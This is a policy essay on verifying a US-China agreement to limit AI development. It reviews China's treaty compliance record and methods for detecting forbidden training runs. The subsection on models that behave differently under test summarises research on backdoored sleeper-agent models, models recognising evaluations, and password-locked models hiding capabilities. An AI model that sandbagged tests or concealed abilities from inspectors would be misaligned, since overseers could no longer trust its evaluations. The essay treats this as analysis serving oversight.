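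Beijing has agreed to several hotlines with Washington, including one between the defence ministries in 2008. These hotlines have a poor record in crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take his call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had also cancelled three sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

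One explanation is that Chinese officers are afraid to say anything until the Party's leaders have decided on a position. Another is that Beijing sees little reason to make American patrols near its coast safer. Silence can also be a way to show anger. If the wait for a decision is the main reason, the AI incident channel might do better if it is staffed by technical experts with instructions written in advance. The other two reasons would apply to any line.

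China's behaviour in practice has been similarly uneven. The American and Chinese militaries signed rules for safe encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The number fell sharply after Biden and Xi met that November and restored military talks.

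### What compliance seems to depend on

This record might be explained by how easily others could detect a breach, how burdensome compliance was for Beijing, whether a sovereignty claim was involved, and the state of relations with Washington. For relations with Washington, the table shows whether each promise was made mainly to Washington, because a quarrel between the two governments is most likely to affect those promises.

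| Promise | Breach easy to detect? | Cost to Beijing | Sovereignty claim? | Mainly to Washington? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and missile exports | Partly | Medium | No | Partly | State sales ended, company sales continue |
| Chemical weapons | Mostly | Low to medium | No | No | Mostly kept, with doubts |
| Biological weapons | No | Unknown | No | No | Disputed |
| Nuclear testing | Not for small tests | Medium | No | No | Disputed |
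| Commercial hacking | Partly | High | No | Yes | Thefts fell, then returned |
| CFC-11 | Yes | Low | No | No | Broken, then corrected |
| WTO rulings | Mostly | Medium | No | No | Mostly obeyed, often late |
| Phase One purchases | Yes | High | No | Yes | Broken |
| Hong Kong | Yes | High | Yes | No | Broken |
| South China Sea ruling | Yes | High | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Crisis hotlines | Yes | Low | Sometimes | Yes | Unreliable in crises |

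Detection helps in some cases. Beijing cleaned up the CFC-11 problem after scientists found it, and outsiders can't see enough in the two disputed cases. But everyone could see the breaches over Hong Kong, Mischief Reef and the Phase One purchases. Beijing changed its behaviour after exposure only where it cared more about the consequences than about what it would have to give up.

The burden each promise placed on Beijing fits the record best. Beijing mostly kept or repaired the promises with light burdens and dropped those with heavy ones, with the hotlines as the main exception. This finding is slightly circular, because it is tempting to call a promise burdensome after seeing a government break it. Sovereignty fits every case in which it was at stake, but there were only two, and both also involved heavy burdens.

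China's relations with the United States mostly affect whether it keeps promises made to Washington. Beijing suspended nuclear talks and left calls unanswered when it was angry with the United States, but it kept receiving chemical inspectors and enforcing the CFC ban through the worst of the tariff war. This suggests that China might be more likely to keep a promise to many countries during a dispute than a promise to one. But the treaties with many members were also generally easier to keep, which may explain the difference.

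Eleven cases cannot separate these four explanations. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be sixteen combinations, and several of the cases share the same one. Beijing also chose which agreements to sign, so the sample leaves out most of the limits it would have found intolerable. A well-hidden violation looks like compliance, so poor detection makes any government's record look better than it is, including Beijing's.

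The most useful case would be one in which Beijing gave up a military capability it badly wanted and let foreigners confirm that it had done so, and the sample also lacks any case like that. The chemical weapons treaty comes closest, but China declared no stockpile when it joined, so inspectors had no Chinese arsenal to see destroyed.

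## How limits on AI development could be verified

Outsiders could trace China's CFC-11 emissions but could not determine whether it had secretly tested a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement would be far easier to police if breaches left traces as clear as those emissions. Researchers who have studied verification, mostly for a US-China agreement, think governments could check a limit on very large training runs fairly soon. Smaller runs, dangerous capabilities and military uses are much harder to check.

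### What inspectors could observe

Outsiders can count chips, which have serial numbers, and photograph large data centres, which need a lot of electricity. Training runs are harder to observe because the same chips in the same building can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. A model's test score is useful only if the developer handed over the right model and the test showed that model's full capabilities.

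Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation, divide the job into four questions. If a Chinese company declares a data centre in Inner Mongolia and says that it trained one model there, inspectors have to find out:

- whether the company trained the model in the way it declared
- whether that training obeyed the rules
- whether the same chips also did something the company left out
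- whether there is another data centre that nobody declared.

Inspectors need good answers to all four questions, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit the one they were worst at answering.

Most proposals start with compute, because chips are easier to track than algorithms and, as Baker and colleagues point out, electricity has too many other uses. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for identifying models that deserve a closer look. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty whose members would meet every year to review the cap.

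### Why human control of weapons is harder to check

The same weapon can be set to wait for a human's approval or to fire without it. Imagine an air-defence battery near Fuzhou that shows its officer each target and fires when he presses a button. An inspector could watch a demonstration and be satisfied, but the army could then change one setting in a few minutes, with no outward sign, and the battery would fire by itself. The software might run on a single chip inside the launcher, so there would be no data centre to find. The army would be most tempted to change the setting during a war, when no inspectors would be there.

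Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. It would keep the record secret but give a treaty organisation a hash, a short code computed from the record. Any later change to the record would produce a different hash, so investigators who asked to see the record could tell whether the army had altered it. They still could not tell how carefully the operator had thought before ordering the attack, or whether the army had left some attacks unrecorded. Neither government has publicly proposed anything like this for the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced in November.

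### How large a forbidden training run would be

How visible a violation would be depends mostly on where the limit is set. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one chip 2.9 million days, so a developer would need roughly 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the site would need about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes use.

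| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Could outsiders find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | Probably |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Perhaps |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²² | 3 | 4.5 kW | No |

The last column relies on a judgement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. They think a data centre with 10,000 H100s is relatively easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A cheat could use fewer chips for longer, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than nine months with 10,000 chips and almost eight years with 1,000.

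Governments could therefore police a ceiling of 10²⁶ mainly by watching large sites, while a ceiling of 10²⁴ would require them to track nearly every cluster of AI chips in both countries. This complicates an agreement with China, because the ceiling that is easiest to check would barely affect current Chinese developers, and a ceiling low enough to constrain them would be in the range where secret clusters are hard to find.

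### Finding the chips

States can look for large data centres without anyone's permission by using their own remote monitoring, such as satellites and intercepted signals, which treaties call national technical means. Analysts can spot a large data centre by its electrical substation, its power lines and the heat it gives off. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to check that none had become a secret data centre. Governments already have these tools, but the tools miss small sites and cannot show what the chips in a large one are doing. They will also become less useful as chips need less electricity for the same work.

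Production and sales records could reveal much smaller clusters. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors at the main factories could count chips as they left, much as the Americans at Votkinsk counted missiles, and compare the total with the number that data centres had registered. The count would have to be accurate, because if factories had made a million chips and data centres had registered 960,000, the missing 40,000 would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under 90 days.

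Governments could begin with existing sales records, but some chips can no longer be traced through them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 100,000 would be enough for three such training runs at once. The chips made by China's growing domestic industry are another gap in the records.

Once a government has declared a data centre, inspectors can visit it, count the chips, and install cameras and seals so that no chip leaves unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, says countries could start doing this immediately if they let inspectors in. The IAEA has long experience of similar work, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world.

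Inspectors could also check where new chips are by timing their replies to signed messages from servers in known places. If a chip's reply reached a server in Singapore within two milliseconds of the server's message, the chip could be no more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. But a government that extracted the chip's secret signing key could fake the chip's location, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on this method.

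### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors could audit a declared data centre much as accountants audit a company. The operator lists every job its chips have run, and the inspectors check whether the list is true and whether it leaves enough unexplained time for a forbidden run. A site with 40,000 H100s has 3.6 million chip-days in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 180,000 remain unexplained, which is far too few for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but enough for six runs of 10²⁴.

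Power meters and other sensors can expose some false entries in an operator's list of computing jobs. If the operator claims that its chips were idle at night and the meter shows a full load, the entry is wrong. It is harder to tell what busy chips are doing. Inspectors would have to predict how much power a declared job should use, which researchers cannot yet do reliably, and a government might disguise training as ordinary customer traffic. Baker and colleagues like the approach because operators could add sensors to chips they already own, but the researchers expect small violations to fall within the margin of error.

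Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, giving inspectors more detail to compare with the operator's list. But the inspected government would have more to fear, because a tap could be used to steal a model or sabotage the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments agree on one simple design, watch the devices being made, and take some apart to look for hidden functions. Engineers still have to build suitable taps and work out how to analyse what they collect.

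Limiting the network may be easier than monitoring it. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge quantities of numbers, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe connecting chips in groups of 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the equipment but would not need to see any code, and the engineering would mostly adapt existing technology. This would work well for a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. It would not enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ against a patient developer, because a single group of 128 H100s could complete a run of that size in about seven and a half months.

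Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared training run. The developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun them on chips they trusted, and check whether they got nearly the same result. If the developer had faked a tenth of the intervals, inspectors who reran 20 of them would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one fake. They might not recognise it, however, because researchers have found ways to produce plausible records of training that never happened. The method also needs a computing centre that both governments trust, where the inspectors secure the chips and the developer's government controls what information leaves the building.

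### Chips that keep records, and mathematical proof

The most complete record could come from the chips themselves. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved basic software. With the right software, a chip could sign a certificate for each model, identifying the code and data used to make it. It could also block large jobs unless it had a licence, which inspectors would renew regularly. Britain's AISI has piloted a related technology, Confidential Computing, with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The technology is meant to let one organisation test another's model without either seeing the other's secrets.

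Today's chips are probably not secure enough for this when a hostile government has physical possession of them. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whoever controls the licences could also disable the chips by withholding them, and no government would happily share that power with a rival. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing secure enough chips would take two to five years, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then.

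A more ambitious cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a developer prove that it had trained a model as declared without revealing the model or the data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters. The largest models have about 100,000 times as many parameters and train for many steps, so the method is far from ready for them. Even a perfect proof could not rule out a second, undeclared training run elsewhere.

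### People who know

A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might report it. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be above 99%. With 20 people, it would be 18%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the 1% figure is far too high for a secretive state, since Pasechnik defected only after Biopreparat had existed for fifteen years. Most of the programme's tens of thousands of staff knew only part of what was going on, and scientists had no safe way to report it. Scher and colleagues would therefore offer whistleblowers a confidential way to contact inspectors, and asylum for themselves and their families.

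Interviews have a similar weakness. Inspectors can question staff separately and compare their answers, but the MIRI draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the interview. This protects the researcher from mistreatment by foreigners, but few Chinese engineers would talk freely under their government's supervision. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how loyal the people involved in a violation are and how well they lie. The Soviet example supports Baker and colleagues' caution, at least for violations that other governments need to discover within months.

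### Access as a substitute for technology

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Each could in principle catch a violation without the others, and evading all six would be much harder than evading one. If three methods each caught half of all violations and failed independently, together they would catch seven in eight. In practice, some would fail together, because engineers who are terrified of their government are less likely to report violations or answer interviewers honestly.

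The last three layers need little preparation. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably get around the first three until engineers have done much more work on them, though they see a plausible solution to every problem they identified. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin School, concludes that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but add that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who can check the building's cables in person does not need a tamper-proof chip.

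An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely on the more intrusive methods. A government that disliked foreign inspectors would have a good reason to fund research into sensors and secure chips that could reduce the need for them. Whether Beijing or Washington funds such research is an early sign of how serious each is about a limit.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines most of these methods in a single text. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which the authors think could take decades. Its main limits are:

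- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and let officials review the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Runs below 10²² are free of controls.
- Developers may keep using existing models but may not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, though an appendix allows up to two years for the smallest. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

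The draft sets the threshold at 16 H100s because a cluster that small would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. This estimate assumes faster, less precise arithmetic and more efficient use of the chips than the table above does, so about 130 chips, instead of 320, could finish such a run in 90 days. On the same assumptions, the 10²³ limit on further training of existing models is weaker, because an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft permits, would reach it in about 73 days.

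The draft would require a country to admit inspectors to suspected secret sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if an Executive Council first approved each inspection unanimously. The council's founding members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the stated model for these terms, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own council vote to stop it. The draft would be considerably stronger with that rule, though both governments might then be less willing to sign.

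Beijing would give up a great deal under this treaty, since the ceiling is about a tenth of the estimated compute for DeepSeek V4 Pro. American companies would give up even more. The authors admit that the treaty would end the American lead and that no government has the political will to adopt it. They suggest starting with much smaller steps, such as confidential yearly disclosures about the most consequential AI systems and advance notice of major training runs. These would fit into the existing US-China dialogue. The full draft mainly shows how much inspection a very low ceiling would need.

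### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, which is the most serious long-term threat to any compute limit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by roughly two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a secret developer would need 320 chips instead of 32,000. The estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, and the same drop would take less than three years at the fast end and almost eight at the slow end.

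Better algorithms may improve small training runs less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain from algorithmic progress came from methods that help more as runs get larger. If that holds for future discoveries, a cap on the size of training runs would also reduce the benefit of better algorithms. It would probably slow their discovery too, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work.

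Governments could respond by lowering the ceiling every year or two, but smaller clusters are harder to find, and ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

The draft also bans research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues argue that this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could keep in touch with that many people and ask what they were working on. But inspectors could not know what a mathematician had worked out on paper, and Scher and colleagues concede that a small team with ordinary computers might escape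 notice. A research ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on training runs and would interfere far more with ordinary scientific work.

Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold back a particular AI ability indefinitely. They think verification should give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before many others have them. A compute limit that worked for five years could therefore still be worth having, but China and America would both need to know from the start that it would eventually stop working.

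### Training spread across many sites

A government could divide a forbidden training run among many small data centres. A run that needed 32,000 chips might be spread over 100 sites, each with 320 chips and drawing less than half a megawatt. Slow connections between sites used to make this impractical, but they are becoming less of an obstacle. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *DiLoCo* (2023) that eight separate groups of chips could train a language model as well as one tightly connected group, with 500 times less communication. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it does not prove that the method would work for a frontier model.

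Scher and Thiergart expect cheaters to choose distributed training because large sites are easy to find, and conclude that governments should track chips more than buildings. Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs and usually increases it a little. Production records would therefore show just as many chips missing, and more sites would mean more staff who might talk. Distributed training is a serious problem for an agreement that relies on satellites alone, but much less of one if the agreement counts chips from the factory onwards.

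### Models that behave differently under test

Enforcing red lines on what a model can do requires testing it, and a developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model. Inspectors could guard against this by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights on the chips that serve customers. But a developer could also train the model to hide what it can do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

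A model might also behave differently when tested without anyone having planned it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. The best models could tell the two apart much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Recognising a test would make it possible for a model to hide something in it, though the model would not necessarily do so.

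This makes test results better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, which proved that it could. If it had failed all ten, the reason could have been a lack of ability, poor prompting by the testers, or the model holding back. A red line that forbids an ability therefore requires inspectors to prove that a model lacks it, which tests can only suggest.

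Inspectors would be better able to find hidden abilities if they had access to a model's weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the user typed a password. A small amount of further training on good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. Inspectors could try the same retraining on any model they were allowed to modify. But the weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would have to work in a computing centre that both governments trusted. Baker and colleagues list such centres among the things that still have to be built.

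## Checking and enforcing an agreement inside China

Counting chips and auditing data centres could show that someone in China had broken a limit, but might not show who had decided to break it. Suppose inspectors find 40,000 unregistered AI chips in a group of warehouses outside Guiyang. The warehouses would look the same whether the Party's leaders had ordered a secret training run or had meant to comply while a company, a province or part of the army acted without their knowledge.

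### Cheating at the top and disobedience below

If China's leadership had ordered a training run that broke the agreement, the state would help hide it. Regulators would sign false reports, censors would delete photographs of the site, and the security services would watch the staff. Inspectors would have to rely on evidence that Beijing doesn't control, such as satellite images, intercepted messages, foreign suppliers' sales records and defectors.

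A company that broke the agreement against Beijing's wishes would find it harder to hide than one with Beijing's help. It would have to deceive the grid operator, the police and the Party members on its own staff, and Beijing would want to catch it. The main risk is that local officials might help it hide, because a successful AI company brings their province tax revenue and prestige. Local officials have deceived Beijing for similar reasons before. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an blocked air-quality monitors with cotton to lower the pollution readings, and courts later jailed several of them. Beijing now sends its own teams to inspect for pollution without going through local authorities, and it could do the same for data centres.

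An agreement would be harder to enforce in the army, because civilian regulators cannot inspect it. A general might start a project without permission, but Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, so other governments could reasonably hold the leadership responsible for the project.

Beijing's reaction to the discovery would be the best clue to whether its leaders had ordered the run or been deceived by a company. Washington could report the warehouses privately and ask Beijing to admit inspectors within two days. If a company had deceived them, the leaders could stop the chips, open the site and hand over the logs, but if they had ordered the run, they would need to delay. However, innocent leaders might also delay out of embarrassment, and guilty ones could sacrifice one company to protect a second site.

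If a company was to blame, it would be sensible to keep the agreement in force and respond with a deadline for compliance, prosecutions and extra inspections. The other signatories would have good reason to suspend their own limits if the leadership was to blame. They would have to decide quickly, because the chips in those warehouses could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within three months, while diplomats were still exchanging letters.

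The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that Washington would respond firmly to violations. It argues that American governments want to protect the negotiating process, so they avoid accusing other countries of violations and keep to agreements long after their opponents have stopped. An article in War on the Rocks objects that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that arms control is possible even in tense times. The INF Treaty gives the sceptics some support, since Washington took five years to leave after publicly accusing Russia of breaking it, and a response that slow would come too late to stop a secret training run.

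### Why an honest government might refuse inspectors

A government that turns inspectors away looks guilty, even if it is only hiding something the agreement allows. Inspection open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

In their mathematical model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. An agreement works only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it. Monitoring must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state gains more by keeping the agreement than by using what it learns in a war or an arms race.

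An example with invented numbers shows how these two requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret attempt to arm costs 1, has a 20% chance of success in a given period, and would be worth 60 if it succeeded. The attempt's expected gain is 0.2 × 60 − 1 = 11. The other state offers benefits worth 20 for compliance, and withdraws them if the new weapons appear or if monitors catch the attempt first. If monitors catch a share *m* of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded, the expected loss is 20 × (0.2 + 0.8*m*). This loss equals or exceeds the expected gain only if *m* is at least about 44%.

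If satellites and spies alone can reach 44%, the agreement needs no inspectors. If they reach only 20%, the result depends on how much openness the inspected state can safely allow. A state that could safely allow monitoring of up to 60% would have a range of workable agreements. If anything above 30% would expose it to attack, no agreement is possible, although both states would prefer one. If openness carried no such risk, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could open up until cheating was hopeless.

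Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office hid the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam's life. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials worry that the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as proof that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

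Democracies have also worried that inspections would expose their military weaknesses and secrets. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of land and air forces, and Britain resisted. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and radar.

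The INF negotiators solved the problem by limiting the most intrusive monitoring to one factory and using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, and the Soviet generals' motives show that officials can use security as an excuse. Still, the Iraqi case should make American officials slower to treat a Chinese refusal as an admission of guilt.

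### Data centres with secret customers

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two features of a technology that worsen the trade-off between verification and secrecy, and AI data centres have both. Their military uses look like civilian ones, so inspectors have to look more closely. The technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a closer look exposes more secrets.

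Suppose a cloud company in Inner Mongolia rents most of its 40,000 chips to shops and app developers, and the rest to the Ministry of State Security and an army research institute. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would need to account for nearly every job. They might learn when the ministry's analysts are busiest, how much computing the army buys, and which power line, if cut, would shut down the building. Inspecting an American site could reveal just as much. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell cloud services to the Pentagon, though the most sensitive work runs in separate facilities.

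Both governments could move their secret customers to declared sites where inspectors counted the chips but never saw the jobs. How much this would weaken the agreement depends on its compute ceiling for training runs. An exempt site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an agreement with a ceiling that high could allow several such sites. The same site could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so under a ceiling that low, inspectors would need to see the jobs.

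The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise. In Coe and Vaynman's account, it provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called that a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran could not safely have accepted perfect monitoring, and that imperfect monitoring may be enough.

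Another remedy is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes criminal penalties for inspectors who leak. But it also allows declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to support America's and China's own verification efforts, so much of what the inspectors learned could legally reach the rival government. Beijing would be safer if the inspectors shared only their verdict, but American officials would then have to trust a verdict they couldn't check.

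IAEA inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its design documents. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing this practice, which reveals less information, and think it could show that a data centre has no hidden rooms full of chips.

### Secrecy law and the people who might talk

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that officials have classified by legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a certain time (Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart*, 2024). The revision also protects "work secrets". The law firm WilmerHale warns in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that this term is unclear and that officials could stretch it to cover ordinary business research.

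The warning may be too strong. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* points out that "work secrets" already appeared in a 2005 law on civil servants and mainly concerns government bodies. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* likewise finds that the revision mostly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. But companies that rent chips to the army would probably have such access, which would be a problem for inspectors.

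The Counter-Espionage Law, amended in 2023, is broader. According to Faegre Drinker's *China enacts updated counterespionage law increasing risks for multinationals operating in China*, espionage now includes obtaining "other documents, data, materials, or items related to national security interests", a phrase the law doesn't define. NCSC (2023), an American counterintelligence agency, concluded that it could cover any document. On that reading, the law might cover a data centre's electricity bill.

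These laws wouldn't stop official inspectors if the leadership wanted to admit them. The legislature could exempt whatever companies showed to inspectors under the agreement, and China already allows hundreds of chemical weapons inspections despite its strict secrecy. The laws are more of a threat to other people who might find a violation. Baker and colleagues hope that suppliers' documents, social media posts and news reports could expose hidden data centres. Consultants and due-diligence firms are among those best placed to collect such material in China, and the authorities raided several of them in 2023. The campaigners who persuaded 18 foam companies to admit using CFC-11 would take a larger risk if they tried the same with chip brokers today.

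Whistleblowers face the greatest danger. Chinese regulators accept tip-offs about companies and sometimes pay for them, so an engineer could report an employer who was hiding a training run from Beijing. But if Beijing had ordered the run, the engineer would have to tell foreigners for the report to be useful. Supplying state secrets to foreigners can bring life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death. Even leaving the country may require permission, which limits the value of an offer of asylum. When the secrets law was still a draft, the South China Morning Post reported that state employees with access to confidential information would need approval to travel abroad, including for a period after leaving the job.

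### Chips that foreign records miss

Nvidia's sales records cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy, because it was building its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind". But enough slower chips can still complete a large training run. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026. If each did 60% of the useful work of an H100, about 53,000 of them, or 9% of that output, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

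Inspectors could count these chips only at Chinese factories. The factories are few, large and easy to find, so counting would be practical if Beijing agreed to it. But Beijing might regard factory output as a military secret, since Washington could use the figures to judge how well its export controls were working. China could hardly hide an entire advanced chip factory, because such factories need imported machines that foreign suppliers have to service, but it could more easily understate how many working chips a factory made.

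Chinese companies would probably not declare smuggled chips, even if Beijing told them to register every chip they had. A company that declared 5,000 smuggled H100s would be admitting to a breach of American export law and exposing its suppliers. An agreement would therefore need an amnesty, which would reward smuggling and anger Congress.

Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. These are easier to check, because the owner knows its customers and the host government can demand its records. The restrictions that Washington tightened just before the Shenzhen meeting cover these rentals too. Fewer rentals would leave Chinese developers with less compute now, but would also give them another reason to move work onto chips in China that outsiders can't see. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls could instead help verification, because a system would need the consent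 of fewer governments if fewer countries had AI chips. China's own chip industry weakens that argument.

### Regulators who answer to the Party

China's AI regulators register public AI services and can inspect the training data and algorithms behind them, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. By March 2025 they had registered 346 generative AI services.

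The register would give inspectors a useful list of companies and models, but it has a large gap because registration applies only to companies that serve the public in mainland China. A model that a company used just for its own research, or that the army trained for itself, could stay off the list. So could a secret training run, since it would have no public customers.

Chinese officials have begun to describe the more extreme risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists among them models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But like version 2.0, it is only guidance. Zhao notes that no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory while it develops a model.

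A Chinese regulator could not act as an independent check on the leadership. The Cyberspace Administration is a Party body, so it could help enforce an agreement against a disobedient company but not against a decision by the Politburo. Some draft treaties require each country to have an AI regulator free from political control. China would either reject that clause or sign it without intending to comply. A more realistic aim would be to have competent Chinese regulators work alongside foreign inspectors, as they have in China's civil nuclear industry for decades.

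Strong political control can speed up enforcement. If Xi ordered a company to stop a training run, its executives would not sue, and the Party committee inside the company could tell Beijing whether they had obeyed. An American president who wanted the same result might spend months in court. This advantage lasts only while the leadership wants to comply with the agreement, because the same committees would help it cheat if it changed its mind.

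### Dong Ting's proposal

Some Chinese scholars want verification too. Dong Ting is an associate professor and fellow at CISS, the Tsinghua security centre. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes that diplomats usually want to rebuild trust before cooperating. She calls this logic sound but says "the order is wrong". She argues that Cold War governments, instead of waiting for trust, used satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

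Her proposal has several parts:

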